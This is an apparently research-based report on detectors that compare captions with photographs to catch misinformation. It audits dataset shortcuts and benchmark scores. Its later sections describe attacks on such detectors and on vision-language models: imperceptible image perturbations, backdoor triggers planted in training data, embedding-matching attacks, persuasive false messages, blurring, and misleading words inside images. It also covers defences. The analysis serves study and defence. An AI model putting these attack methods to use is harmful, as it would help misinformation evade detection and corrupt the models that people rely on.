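| CLIP | 62.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| VINVL | 65.4% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| SSDL | 65.6% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| DT-Transformer | 65.7% | 26.3% | 42.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' detector | 68.2% | 29.5% | 34.6% |

VINVL, SSDL and DT-Transformer are almost equally accurate and differ mainly in which error they make more often. Zhang and colleagues' detector makes both errors less often than CLIP. Compared with VINVL, its rate is 4.7 points lower for one error and 0.4 points higher for the other.

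Their detector splits a caption into simple statements and uses a vision-language model to check whether the photograph supports each one. Another network then ranks the yes-or-no answers by how well they indicate whether the caption and photograph match. The ranking is needed because many "no" answers don't indicate a mismatch. For instance, a sports caption may give the final score while the photograph shows a single moment of play. Without the ranking, the FAR was 42.8% and the FRR was 33.5%. Adding it lowered one of these error rates by 13.3 points and raised the other by 1.1.

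Half of the pairs in NewsCLIPpings are mismatched, so these error rates look more acceptable than they would be in use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are misleading, all of them out-of-context pairs as difficult as those in the benchmark. The CLIP model trained on all the data would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag about 218 true posts, for a precision of about 20%. A detector with an error rate of 19% on both kinds of post, roughly the best accuracy reported here without outside evidence, would catch 81 and wrongly flag 171, or about two true posts for every misleading one.

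## Datasets that can be solved from one input alone

A detector can score well on text-image pairs without comparing them if the text or the image alone is enough to predict the label, as the captions were in *NepOOC-M*. The literature calls this "unimodal bias"; this report calls it a single-modality shortcut. Shortcuts often come from the way researchers assemble a dataset. If the true posts come from newspapers and the false ones from Reddit, a model that can tell newspaper prose from Reddit prose labels most of them correctly. Readers who see only the score of a detector that uses both inputs may then attribute that score to the comparison between text and image.

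Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply three checks for this problem in *UNMATCH*. Their detector matches each word of a claim to the part of the picture that fits it best, and each part of the picture to the best-fitting word. They tested it on 838 image-claim pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes.

- They trained a text-only model on the same data. Its macro-F1 was 57.9%, compared with 69.8% for the full detector.
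- They kept related articles, repeated claims and duplicate images together when they split the data, so that no model could score by remembering an image from training.
- They gave the claims other claims' images. The match scores fell and the predicted probability of falsehood rose, so the detector does respond to the pairing.

A detector can pass the third check fairly easily because a reassigned picture often shows an unrelated subject, whereas the picture in a real misleading post usually fits the topic.

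### Twitter, COSMOS and Fakeddit

Papadopoulos and colleagues audited several popular datasets in the study that introduced VERITE. Their detector passes CLIP embeddings to a small transformer, a network that uses attention to relate its inputs. They trained it on text alone, on images alone and on both. They also trained a simpler version that concatenates the two embeddings.

| Test set | Text only | Image only | Both, concatenated | Both, transformer |
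|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 66.9% | 61.8% |
| Fakeddit | 90.9% | 90.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

The Twitter set comes from a 2016 image-verification contest, and researchers have since used it to compare fake-news detectors. Five earlier detectors that use both text and images, including SpotFake, scored between 71.5% and 83.1%, so the image-only model beat them all. These systems use different encoders, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But the rise from 71.5% to 83.1% is not evidence that detectors got better at comparing text with images, because a model given only the images does as well.

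The dataset's design explains much of this. Many of its pictures are edited, so the evidence of fakery is in the image itself. Its 16,440 training tweets share 410 images, about 40 tweets per image, so a detector learns to give the text little weight. In one example, the transformer predicted "true" for a picture with each of three different tweets.

The test set has 1,090 tweets but only 104 images, so each image accounts for about one percentage point of accuracy on average. The image-only model's four-point lead over the transformer could therefore come from about four images. Many of the gains that earlier papers reported on this test set could also come from a few images.

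The published code for two detectors from those papers, MVAE and SpotFake, also suggests that their developers chose settings using the test data, which inflates scores. Papadopoulos and colleagues did the same for the Twitter row of the table above to keep the results comparable. When they instead chose settings using held-out training data, the image-only model fell to 81.0% and the transformer to 76.7%, so the image-only model still led.

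On COSMOS, the text is the stronger input. The true pairs come from news outlets and the misleading ones from Snopes, so a text model may partly be recognising the source. In a sample of 200 pairs, apparently all misleading, 48% were one-sided: 41% were false claims with a decorative picture, and 7% were pictures whose caption only reinforced their message. The other 52% were miscaptioned images.

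The text-only model's 72.6% also depends on its training data, the synthetic set CHASMA-D, whose false captions come from Reddit. When the researchers trained on NewsCLIPpings, where only the pairing of image and caption is wrong, the text-only model scored 50.0% on COSMOS and the transformer 52.6%. That training removed the shortcut, but what the transformer learned about mismatches barely helped it on COSMOS.

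Fakeddit is a collection of over a million Reddit posts with "weak" labels, meaning that nobody checked each post. From a sample of 300, the researchers roughly estimated that 45% were one-sided, mostly altered images, and only 14% were misinformation in which text and image work together. Most of the rest were memes, visual jokes and similar material. Either input alone reaches 90% on Fakeddit, and adding the other raises this by about four points.

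### Modality balancing

VERITE tries to remove such shortcuts through modality balancing, which means that the same image or text appears in both a true and a misleading pair. The bridge example from Murmansk supplies three pairs:

| Image | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Murmansk bridge | The bridge collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | True |
| Murmansk bridge | The bridge collapsed in 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine | Miscaptioned |
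| Chilean bridge | The bridge collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | Out of context |

An image-only model cannot separate the first pair from the second, and a text-only model cannot separate the first from the third.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built the set from 260 Snopes articles and 78 Reuters articles, published between 2001 and January 2023. They excluded one-sided cases and took the false caption, the true caption and the image from each article. They deleted words such as "allegedly" that could give the answer away, and reworded the false captions to follow the grammar of the true ones. They found the out-of-context images by searching Google Images for key words from the true captions. The set contains 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned images and 324 out-of-context pairs.

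The balance is incomplete because the false text and the Chilean photograph each appear only once. A perfect text-only model could recognise all 338 false captions, but the true captions appear in both true and out-of-context pairs, so it would do best by calling them all true. It would then get 676 of 1,000 pairs right, or 67.6%. A perfect image-only model could reach 66.2% in the same way. When the task is only to separate true from misleading pairs, a score above 67.6% therefore shows that a detector uses both inputs.

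Classifying all three pairs above correctly does not prove that a detector compares the text with the image. Suppose a detector adds one point for a text that sounds false and one point for a picture that looks borrowed. The pairs then score 0, 1 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies them all correctly. Addition failed on the earlier set of four bridge posts because each text and each photograph appeared equally often under both labels. To rule out addition, VERITE would need a fourth pair in which the false text and the Chilean photograph together make a true post, but that pair cannot exist here.

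The images alone seem to contain little information about the correct label. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had image-only models choose among all three labels, the models scored between 33.2% and 37.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

### Scores on VERITE

The researchers trained each type of model on eight mixtures of synthetic data. On average, the transformer given both text and images scored 49.5% over the three classes, compared with 38.9% for text alone and 34.6% for images alone. The best detector reached 52.1%, correctly labelling 70.7% of true pairs, 52.2% of out-of-context pairs and 33.4% of miscaptioned images.

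Two narrower tests show where the second input helps. In the test of true against out-of-context pairs, the text alone is uninformative by design. Text-only models scored about 50%, while the best detector with both inputs scored 72.7%. Image-only models also did poorly, so this is good evidence for cross-checking. In the test of true pairs against miscaptioned images, the best text-only model scored 64.8% and the best detector with both inputs scored 64.5%. Each image in that test appears under both labels but each caption appears only once, so the text-only model can again use wording to predict the label.

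The VERITE results support comparing text with images for the type of post where theory predicts the largest benefit, but give much less support for doing so with miscaptioned images, whose errors are often invisible. They also make the high scores on the older datasets look less impressive, since a detector can reach 80% on Twitter while ignoring the text, but a similar detector that must use both inputs gets about half of the VERITE pairs right.

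Later scores are hard to compare because researchers use different versions of the test. The highest score on the three-class version appears to be 54.2%, which *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) reports for LAMAR, a detector that uses no outside evidence.

On the version of VERITE that merges the two misleading classes, the highest score appears to be 83.9%, from *DEFAME* (2024), a system that lets the vision-language model GPT-4o search the web. GPT-4o alone scored 78.7%, and always answering "misleading" would score about 66%. Both systems exceed the limit for a single input. But GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, later than any of the fact-checks in VERITE, so it may have memorized some of the answers. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

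*A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* (2025) reports that LADLE-MM, a much smaller detector that uses no outside evidence, scores 79.6%, compared with 73.75% for TRUST-VL. The comparison is doubtful because *TRUST-VL* (2025) used a subset of 400 pairs, while LADLE-MM's score probably comes from the full set. Always answering "misleading" scores 66% on the full set but 50% on the subset, where half the pairs are true. A score of 79.6% is impossible on 400 pairs, because 318 correct answers give 79.5% and 319 give 79.75%.

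### Harder training pairs

Changing the training data is one way to discourage shortcuts. Many synthetic datasets contain false captions made by swapping names, places or dates, which can produce nonsense such as an "Indian parliament" in Bangladesh. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted human-written false captions that suited the picture. Their method, CHASMA, starts with a true caption and photograph from a news collection. It then searches about 400,000 misleading Fakeddit captions for the one that CLIP rates as most similar to the true caption half the time, and to the photograph the other half. CHASMA-D is a version without repeated captions.

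Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, 73 were misleading in the intended way and 12 were one-sided. Six were true by accident, such as a photograph of firefighters near a fire captioned "Firemen battling a blaze". The remaining nine were unclear.

Adding CHASMA-D to a dataset of swapped names raised three-class accuracy on VERITE from 47.7% to 52.1%. The paper calls this a 9.2% increase, but that figure is relative, and the gain is 4.4 percentage points. The details do not suggest that the detector learned to rely less on shortcuts:

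| | Without CHASMA-D | With CHASMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, all pairs | 47.7% | 52.1% |
| True pairs | 64.5% | 70.7% |
| Miscaptioned images | 35.2% | 33.4% |
| Out-of-context pairs | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Text only, all pairs | 33.1% | 43.7% |

The text-only model gained more than twice as much as the detector with both inputs, whose lead shrank from 14.6 points to 8.4. Accuracy on miscaptioned images, the type that CHASMA generates, fell slightly. This is probably because CHASMA's true captions come from newspapers and its false ones from Reddit. A text-only model scored 90.1% on CHASMA's test data, so the pairs are still easy to classify by wording alone, even though they are harder for a person who looks at the picture.

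For LAMAR, Papadopoulos and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA rewrite true captions into false ones about the same picture. They chose the instructions for this task by testing how accurately LLaVA classified the resulting captions. High accuracy meant the falsehoods were probably too crude, and chance-level accuracy meant the new captions were often still true. They kept four instructions, for which LLaVA's accuracy was 57–75%. They also removed captions that were much longer than the originals, because LLaVA's captions tended to be wordy.

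LAMAR uses the image and the given caption to predict the embedding of the true caption, then passes the prediction to its classifier. A large difference between the predicted and given captions suggests a falsehood. When tested on distinguishing true pairs from miscaptioned images, LAMAR scored 66.0% after training on LLaVA's captions, 61.2% after training on swapped names and 59.8% after training on CHASMA. Without the predicted caption, its score after training on LLaVA's captions dropped to 62.7%.

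These are real improvements over comparable detectors, but the paper has no text-only baseline trained on LLaVA's captions. The 66.0% is only 1.2 points above the text-only result from the earlier VERITE study, a difference of about eight pairs. On the three-class test, replacing CHASMA with LLaVA's captions raised LAMAR's overall accuracy by one point and mostly changed which mistakes it made. LAMAR correctly labelled 58.6% of miscaptioned images, up from 18.1%, but it also wrongly labelled 41.4% of true pairs as misleading, up from 10.4%.

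Accuracy on synthetic test data was a poor guide to performance on VERITE. The correlation between these scores was slightly negative for two older detectors (−0.29 and −0.17). A detector may score higher on the synthetic data simply because the false captions are easier to recognise.

### Measuring bias in single posts

A dataset-wide score cannot show which posts have a shortcut. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to label individual posts in Fakeddit and MMFakeBench as image-biased, text-biased or balanced, by majority vote of three automatic measures.

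The measure they call modality benefit uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It needs an image-only, a text-only and a combined model. Each model earns as many points as it has inputs if its verdict is right, and none if it is wrong. The image's credit is

φ(image) = ½ [V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

where V is the number of points. The text's credit follows from swapping "image" and "text". If the image-only and combined models are right and the text-only model is wrong, the image gets ½(1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the text gets ½(0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the post counts as image-biased.

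Subtracting the text's credit from the image's leaves V(image) − V(text), so the combined model doesn't affect the label. A post counts as "balanced" whenever both single-input models are right or both are wrong. That includes posts that either model can solve alone, which don't require comparing the text with the image.

The second measure, modality flow, uses the last attention layer of a vision-language model. It multiplies each attention weight by the rate at which the model's loss changes with that weight, then adds up the results separately for the image and the text. A post is balanced if the image and text shares differ by less than 0.25.

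The third measure estimates causal effects. Language and vision models divide the text into key words and the rest, and the image into its main subject and the background. The researchers then calculate how the output would change if one of these parts were blank. They separate the direct effect of, say, the key words from their indirect effect through the part of the system that combines text and image:

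total effect = O(w, f) − O(w\*, f\*)

direct effect = O(w, f\*) − O(w\*, f\*)

indirect effect = O(w, f) − O(w, f\*)

Here O is the output, w the key words, f the combined information, and an asterisk marks a blank version. The post gets the label of the path with the largest effect.

Three people judged 300 posts from each dataset by rating how well they could decide from the image alone, from the text alone and only from both together. They agreed closely, and classed 75% of the Fakeddit posts and 74% of the MMFakeBench posts as balanced. The automatic labels matched theirs as follows:

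| Method | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Modality benefit | 71.7% | 48.7% |
| Modality flow | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Causal effect | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| Majority of the three | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Always answering "balanced" | about 75% | about 74% |

No single measure beats a program that always outputs "balanced". The majority vote does, but its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of detectors. When Lin and colleagues replaced one detector at a time, the vote's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 79.3% on Fakeddit and from 60.0% to 83.3% on MMFakeBench. On both datasets, the lowest accuracy was below that of the program that always outputs "balanced".

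The researchers also checked the labels by hiding parts of the inputs from a detector. Hiding 60% of the text lowered the detector's score by 28.6 points on MMFakeBench's text-biased posts but only 1.2 on its image-biased ones, as expected if the labels are correct. Hiding 60% of the image lowered the score by 3.6 points on image-biased posts and 6.1 on text-biased ones, though the image-biased posts should have had the larger drop. The text-bias labels therefore look more trustworthy than the image-bias labels.

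In the appendix's experiments, a fine-tuned language model given only the text classified every post in MMFakeBench's validation sample correctly, and so did a fine-tuned vision-language model given only the image. People given both inputs scored 56.8% on MMFakeBench, according to *MERIT* (2025). The models probably did so much better because they had learned to recognize how the dataset's makers produced its true and false posts. On Fakeddit, accuracy was 95.2% with text alone, 92.7% with the image alone and 94.6% with both.

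This casts doubt on some of the gains in the previous section. Sharma and Patil's detectors gained 6.9 points on MMFakeBench from a second input, but a second input would add nothing to a strong enough text-only model. It also limits what the human judgments show, since a person may need both inputs to work out that a post is false while a model recognises it from the style of the caption. Some new datasets may not have this problem. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark with reworded claims, tested for stylistic shortcuts and found no strong evidence of them.

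The causal equations could also be used to reduce shortcuts through counterfactual debiasing. A detector calculates how much the text alone affects its verdict, subtracts that effect and judges the post by the remaining indirect effect. Lin and colleagues use the calculation only to label posts, so they provide no evidence that it improves a detector.

In their formulas, the final output is the sum of separate terms for the text, the image and the combination. Subtracting the single-input terms therefore leaves only the combined model's output. If that model has learned to judge posts by their wording, the subtraction does not remove that shortcut. Debiasing can also lower accuracy when the pattern it removes does indicate false posts, as sensational wording may.

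### One-sided posts in real life

Excluding one-sided posts makes VERITE a better test of comparison but a less realistic sample of misinformation. Such posts may be common, as the 48% in COSMOS suggests, though that figure depends on what Snopes chose to check. A detector that must handle all posts will benefit less from comparison than its VERITE score implies.

The size of the difference depends on two quantities besides the share of one-sided posts, a. Let g be the number of points that a second input adds on posts where text and image mislead together, and h the number it costs on one-sided posts. Then

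overall gain = (1 − a) × g − a × h

As an invented example, if comparing text with images raises accuracy by 8 points on posts that need both inputs (g = 8) and lowers it by 3 points on posts that can be solved from one input (h = 3), the overall gain is 2.7 points when 48% of posts can be solved from one input. The gain disappears when that share reaches 73%. A real detector could have a positive h, because extra inputs can distract it. On COSMOS, adding the image to the text-only model lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 10.8 points.

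VERITE's mix of misleading posts also affects how much the second input appears to help. Nearly half of these posts are out-of-context pairs, which the researchers created by searching for a suitable picture, and the second input helped most on these. The miscaptioned images come from posts that fact-checkers found in circulation, and for these the second input added little or nothing in the original study. If miscaptioned images are much more common than out-of-context pairs on a platform, VERITE overstates the benefit of the second input there, even without counting one-sided posts.

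Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest sorting posts first, then sending false claims with decorative pictures to a text-only detector, altered pictures to an image-only detector, and the rest to a detector that uses both inputs. If the sorting is accurate, this would keep the benefit of comparing text with images without its drawbacks on posts that can be judged from one input. The majority vote in *Unveiling Modality Bias* isn't accurate enough for this sorting. When it labelled a post as image-biased or text-biased, the human judges agreed only about 57% of the time on Fakeddit and 69–75% on MMFakeBench, so many posts that need both inputs would go to a detector that uses only one.

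## Deliberate attacks on the text, the image or both

Detectors trained on the Twitter data can learn to rely on the image, so an attacker may be able to fool them by changing only the image. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) measured how badly detectors that use both text and images fail under deliberate attack. They believed this was the first comprehensive test of its kind.

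### Five detectors under attack

Chen and colleagues tested five detectors (Att-RNN, SpotFake, EANN, MVAE and BDANN) on posts from Twitter and Weibo. The text encoders vary, but all five use the same image encoder, VGG-19, which anyone can download. An attacker can therefore study how the detectors process images without seeing the rest of the system.

The image attacks shift pixel values in directions that increase the detector's error, but too slightly for a viewer to notice. The text attacks swap characters or replace words. Readers can still understand the altered text but can easily see that something is wrong with it. The researchers paired 1,000 altered images with the original texts, and 1,000 altered texts with the original images.

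| Posts | Accuracy of the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | Above 70% |
| Image altered | About 30% |
| Text altered | At most 10 points lower than before |
| Both altered (Twitter) | Near 40% |

The Twitter test set has about as many fake tweets as real ones, so guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 30% means that the altered images pushed the detectors towards the wrong label on many posts, rather than only depriving them of information.

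The researchers also simulated a dishonest developer who plants a backdoor, a hidden marker in the training data that later triggers a wrong verdict. They marked between 10% and 70% of BDANN's training examples with a few bright pixels, and in other runs added a meaningless word to the texts. The damage generally grew with the share of marked examples and the size of the pixel marker. One run with only 10% marked caused unexpectedly large damage because nearly all the markers had landed on pictures of two heavily covered events, Hurricane Sandy and the Sochi Olympics. Marking half of the texts reduced accuracy to 63.7%. Few outsiders could tamper with half of a training set, so the result for popular events is probably more worrying. When 10% of the examples were marked, a defence that removes examples that cause unusual clusters in the network's internal activity restored accuracy to 88.4%,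 almost the same as without the attack.

### Unequal attacks

Chen and colleagues conclude that the image is more vulnerable than the text, but some of the difference comes from the attacks they chose. All the image attacks used full knowledge of the image encoder to calculate damaging changes. VIPER, the main text attack on the Twitter data, replaces randomly chosen characters with lookalikes, so it is closer to random noise than to a targeted attack. A second text attack, HotFlip, does use the detector's internal calculations, but it could change at most 10% of the characters.

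Newer text attacks can be far more effective. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) uses a language model to reword claims, which it then tests on text-only systems. It succeeded against ClaimBuster in 97.0% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the best of four older methods, and against Verifact in 40.3%, compared with at most 2.2% for the older methods. Chen and colleagues' detectors might respond differently, but withstanding a weak text attack is poor evidence that a text encoder is robust.

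Researchers have also put much more effort into attacking images than text. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) found that 58 of 65 studies involved images or video. Still, images have a real disadvantage, because readers are less likely to notice thousands of slightly changed pixels than a changed word.

### The missing text-only detector

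Chen and colleagues ask in their title whether two inputs are necessarily better, but they didn't attack a text-only detector under the same conditions. Changes to the picture wouldn't affect such a detector. Papadopoulos and colleagues' text-only model scored 74.7% on their version of the Twitter data, so a loss of 10 points would leave it far above 30%. But it could lose much more than 10 points, because its output depends entirely on the text.

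The closest substitute is *VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025), which compared text-only language models with vision-language models on news articles. The researchers altered the texts with synonyms, misspellings and negations, and the images with blur, noise and resizing. They did not tailor these generic distortions to fool a particular model. Altering the text lowered the F1 score of text-only models by 2.7 to 4.1 points and that of vision-language models by 1.9 to 2.8 points. Altering both the text and the images lowered the vision-language models' score by 9.8 to 12.6 points.

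This seems to show that a second input helps as long as it stays intact, but the figures are questionable. The text-only models are listed as losing 1.8 to 3.2 points when the images are changed, even though they take no images as input. Two different models, InternLM2 and InternVL2, have identical results in every column. Negating a sentence can also change whether it is true, which would make the original label wrong.

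In a separate test, a text-only Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 60.9% when its text was altered. A larger Llama model that used both text and images scored 53.5% when both were altered. Raza and colleagues report that the larger model lost 22.4 points, but they measured this from the text-only model's original score. The final scores suggest that a detector with two inputs can end up less accurate than a text-only one if an attacker controls both inputs. However, this is only one pair of models, and they differ in size as well as inputs.

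### One attack or two

Chen and colleagues also conclude that attacking both inputs does more damage than attacking one. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, since accuracy was about 30% when only the image was altered but near 40% when both were. The settings may have differed between these runs. One of their examples does fit: MVAE caught a fake post when either input was altered alone but missed it when both were.

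In principle, an attacker who can change both the text and the image can do at least as well as one who can change only the image, because they can leave the text alone. But text and image changes chosen independently can interfere with each other. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, give an example in which altering the image changes a model's answer, but altering the image and text independently does not. They call this "1+1<1" and propose an attack that coordinates the two changes. Chen and colleagues' random character swaps may have had a similar effect, because random disturbance tends to move accuracy back towards 50% when an attack has already pushed it down to 30%.

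However, attacks on the text and image do not usually seem to interfere with each other. In one of Zhang, Yi and Sang's tests, a model had to find the right caption for an image. Changing one word of the text succeeded in 10.1% of cases, changing the image in 48.7% and changing both in 64.8%. It is therefore unclear why Chen and colleagues' joint attack looks weaker. The image-only result matters more for the designers' claim that an attacker must fool both inputs, because changing one input was enough in those cases.

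### Swapped pictures and doubtful labels

Chen and colleagues swapped texts and images between real and fake posts about the same event to find out which input the detectors relied on. Swapping the texts made little difference, but the detectors correctly labelled only 6.4% of fake posts that had been given images from real posts.

This is strong evidence that the detectors relied on the image. A detector that used only the image would flag a fake text beside a real image exactly as often as it flags the real post the image came from. A rate of 6.4% is about what one would expect from such a detector if it seldom flags real posts as fake.

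It is weaker evidence that the verdicts were wrong. Many fakes in the Twitter data pair an edited picture with unremarkable text. Suppose a tweet says that a storm has reached New York and shows a doctored photograph of the flooding. If the doctored photograph is swapped for a genuine one of the same storm, the tweet may be accurate, but the test still counts it as fake. Keeping the swaps within one event makes such cases more likely.

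A second test has the opposite problem. The researchers randomly shuffled the images among all the test tweets and found that BDANN's accuracy fell sharply, which they interpret as a failure to handle mismatched images and texts. But a true tweet paired with a photograph of another event can be an out-of-context pair, and then the label "true" is no longer correct. A detector that caught the mismatch and flagged the tweet would be marked wrong. A fair test would require someone to relabel each new pair. Still, BDANN probably did fail to detect the mismatches, since a detector that relies on the image will base its output on whichever image it receives.

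In a third test, the researchers turned the people in the images of fake posts into cartoons, and BDANN's accuracy was only 36.3%. Changing the style does not make a false post true, so the labels are less of a problem. However, the conversion also shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and the lost detail may explain some of the errors.

### Did comparison protect Att-RNN?

Att-RNN was the oldest of the five detectors and slightly less accurate than the others on unaltered posts, but it was somewhat more robust to attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism, which uses the text to weight the image features. They recommend that designers focus more on whether text and image are consistent.

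The advantage can't have been very large under the image attacks, since the researchers say all five detectors fell to about 30%. Besides its attention, Att-RNN also differs from the others in having its own text encoder, and it may give the picture less weight. Even if attention did help, that would not be evidence for cross-checking, because this kind of attention doesn't measure whether the text and image agree.

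It is also unclear whether comparing text with images explains the robustness of two newer detectors. *CAMME* (2025) credits its generated-image detector's resistance to attacks partly to attention between modalities. One rival's F1 score fell from 98.9% to zero under the same attacks, but comparing whole detectors can't isolate the effect of attention. *Fake news detection with GAN-augmented contrastive learning* (2026) reports that its detector loses only 1.1% under attack on Twitter and Weibo data. That detector combines attention between text and image with training on altered examples, and either could explain the small loss.

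An experiment to isolate the cause would keep the encoders, training posts and amount of training the same and change only the fusion step. One version would concatenate the embeddings, a second would use Att-RNN's attention, and a third would use the same attention but calculate its weights from another post's text. If the second version resisted attacks better than the third, the difference would be due to the relation between text and image. A fourth version could measure agreement between the two directly. The researchers would need to design a new attack for each version, because changes calculated to fool one network may work less well on another. They would also need text-only and image-only detectors for comparison.

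Outside fake news, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* comes close to this design. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained only a new fusion step, which compares three inputs. One task was to decide from the words, voice and face in film-review videos whether the speaker's opinion was positive. The attack replaced one word per sentence:

| Fusion | Unaltered | One word altered |
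|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 79.8% | 39.5% |
| Trained on altered inputs, no explicit comparison | 78.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on altered inputs, with comparison | 82.0% | 66.1% |
| Voice and face only | – | 69.8% |

Most of the improvement over concatenation came with training on altered inputs, and the version with comparison scored another 6.7 points higher. Ignoring the text would have worked even better, but that requires knowing beforehand that the text, not the image, was altered.

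This defence needs a third input, which a post with one text and one picture lacks. If the caption and photograph disagree, a detector cannot tell from the pair alone which one to distrust. The mismatch may also be what makes the post misleading, so discounting one input could hide it.

### Attacks on the match itself

No published attack seems to target a news detector that explicitly compares text with images, but researchers have attacked the kind of embedding many of these detectors use. CrossFire, the method in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024), alters an image so that its embedding moves close to that of a target the attacker has chosen. Removing noise from the image did not stop the attack, although the attack worked less well when the target had several elements. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) makes small changes to both images and words that lower the similarity scores of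 matching pairs and raise those of mismatched ones, without querying the model under attack.

If such an attack worked on a news detector, it could cause both kinds of error. Someone could alter the photograph of the Chilean bridge so that it looked the same to readers but its embedding matched the text about Murmansk. The detector would then miss the out-of-context pair. If someone altered the genuine Murmansk photograph so that its embedding no longer matched the text, the detector would flag a true post.

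An attacker may not need access to the detector, because many detectors use the same public encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an image designed to fool an open encoder can be used against any system built on it. Replacing VGG-19 with CLIP therefore doesn't remove the weakness that Chen and colleagues' five detectors shared, because CLIP is also public.

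### When the text overrides the picture

Chen and colleagues' detectors relied too heavily on the image, but vision-language models often rely too heavily on the text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten of these models images with misleading text and found this bias, which they call "blind faith in text". Larger language models were slightly less affected, and further training on examples with varied text reduced the bias.

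In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a false message can change a model's correct answer. They started with 2,000 questions about images and kept the 920 that all 11 models answered correctly. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for a wrong answer. Each message claimed expertise, misinterpreted details in the picture, appealed to emotion or just repeated the claim. After one message, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

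| Model | Repetition | False reasoning | Claimed expertise | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 84.6% |

The two strongest models in the table resisted elaborate arguments fairly well but were more vulnerable to plain repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the messages. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, and all these models are now at least a year old, so current models may be harder to mislead.

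This test differs somewhat from fake-news detection because the false message came from the user, whom these models normally try to help, whereas a detector can be instructed to doubt the text. The result is still a concern for miscaptioned images with a visible error, because a detector that compares image and caption must trust the image over the caption to catch the error.

Models differ in whether they favour the text or the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave models mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked what either the picture or the caption contained. Some models tended to report what was in the picture even when asked about the caption, while others favoured the caption.

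Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for these differences. They used 2,765 questions for which a text and an image supported different answers, and gradually degraded the text by replacing words and the image by blurring it. A simple formula predicted the models' preferences quite well:

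preference for the text's answer = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here e_T and e_V are the strength of the evidence from the text and the image, measured by showing the model each one alone. Evidence for the image's answer counts as negative. The weights β_T and β_V show how heavily the model counts each input, and π₀ is its preference before it sees either. A positive total means that the model prefers the text's answer. For example, suppose e_T = 3, e_V = −2, β_T = 1, β_V = 1.3 and π₀ = 0. The total is 3 − 2.6 = 0.4, so the model follows the text even though it gives the image more weight. Barua and colleagues conclude that the apparent blind faith in text arises largely because the texts provide stronger evidence.

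On questions about scanned documents, mild blurring made one model, Qwen3.5-4B, switch from the image's answer to the text's. This suggests a crude attack that needs no calculation, in which the attacker posts a lower-quality copy of the picture. Readers might not find it suspicious, because blurry pictures are common online.

Adding a term for the interaction between text and image hardly improved the formula's predictions. The models seem to have mostly added up evidence when answering these questions, as the simplest detectors do. But the researchers didn't ask the models whether the text and image agreed, so a model might still compare them when told to.

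The misleading text can also be inside the picture. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs containing misleading words and found that the words significantly reduced models' accuracy. Models with larger language components were less vulnerable. The effect of words in images matters for misinformation because Dufour and colleagues found that the false statement is often written on the image.

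### Defences

Chen and colleagues' simplest defence was to shrink the altered images from about 400 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224, which raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, which disrupts carefully calculated changes. But an attacker who expects the resizing can calculate the changes on the smaller image instead.

To defend against the text attacks, the researchers trained the detectors on altered examples. EANN and MVAE, the two detectors that were sensitive to changes in the text, became more robust. The researchers note that such attacks are difficult to defend against without knowing about them in advance.

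Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, updated the resizing idea by applying strong random transformations to each image before passing it to a vision-language model. This raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially hardened models. The attacker knew everything about the model but did not know about the transformations, so the defence may be weaker against attackers who do.

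A more lasting approach is to use an image encoder that has already been trained on altered images. Malik and colleagues built such encoders into a vision-language model and trained the whole system with them. This raised accuracy on questions about images under strong attacks by 11.7% compared with swapping earlier robust encoders into a finished model. Captions also improved by 28 points on CIDEr, a measure of how closely they resemble captions written by people. The order of training mattered, because a model with an ordinary encoder became worse, both with and without an attack, when the researchers trained it on altered images.

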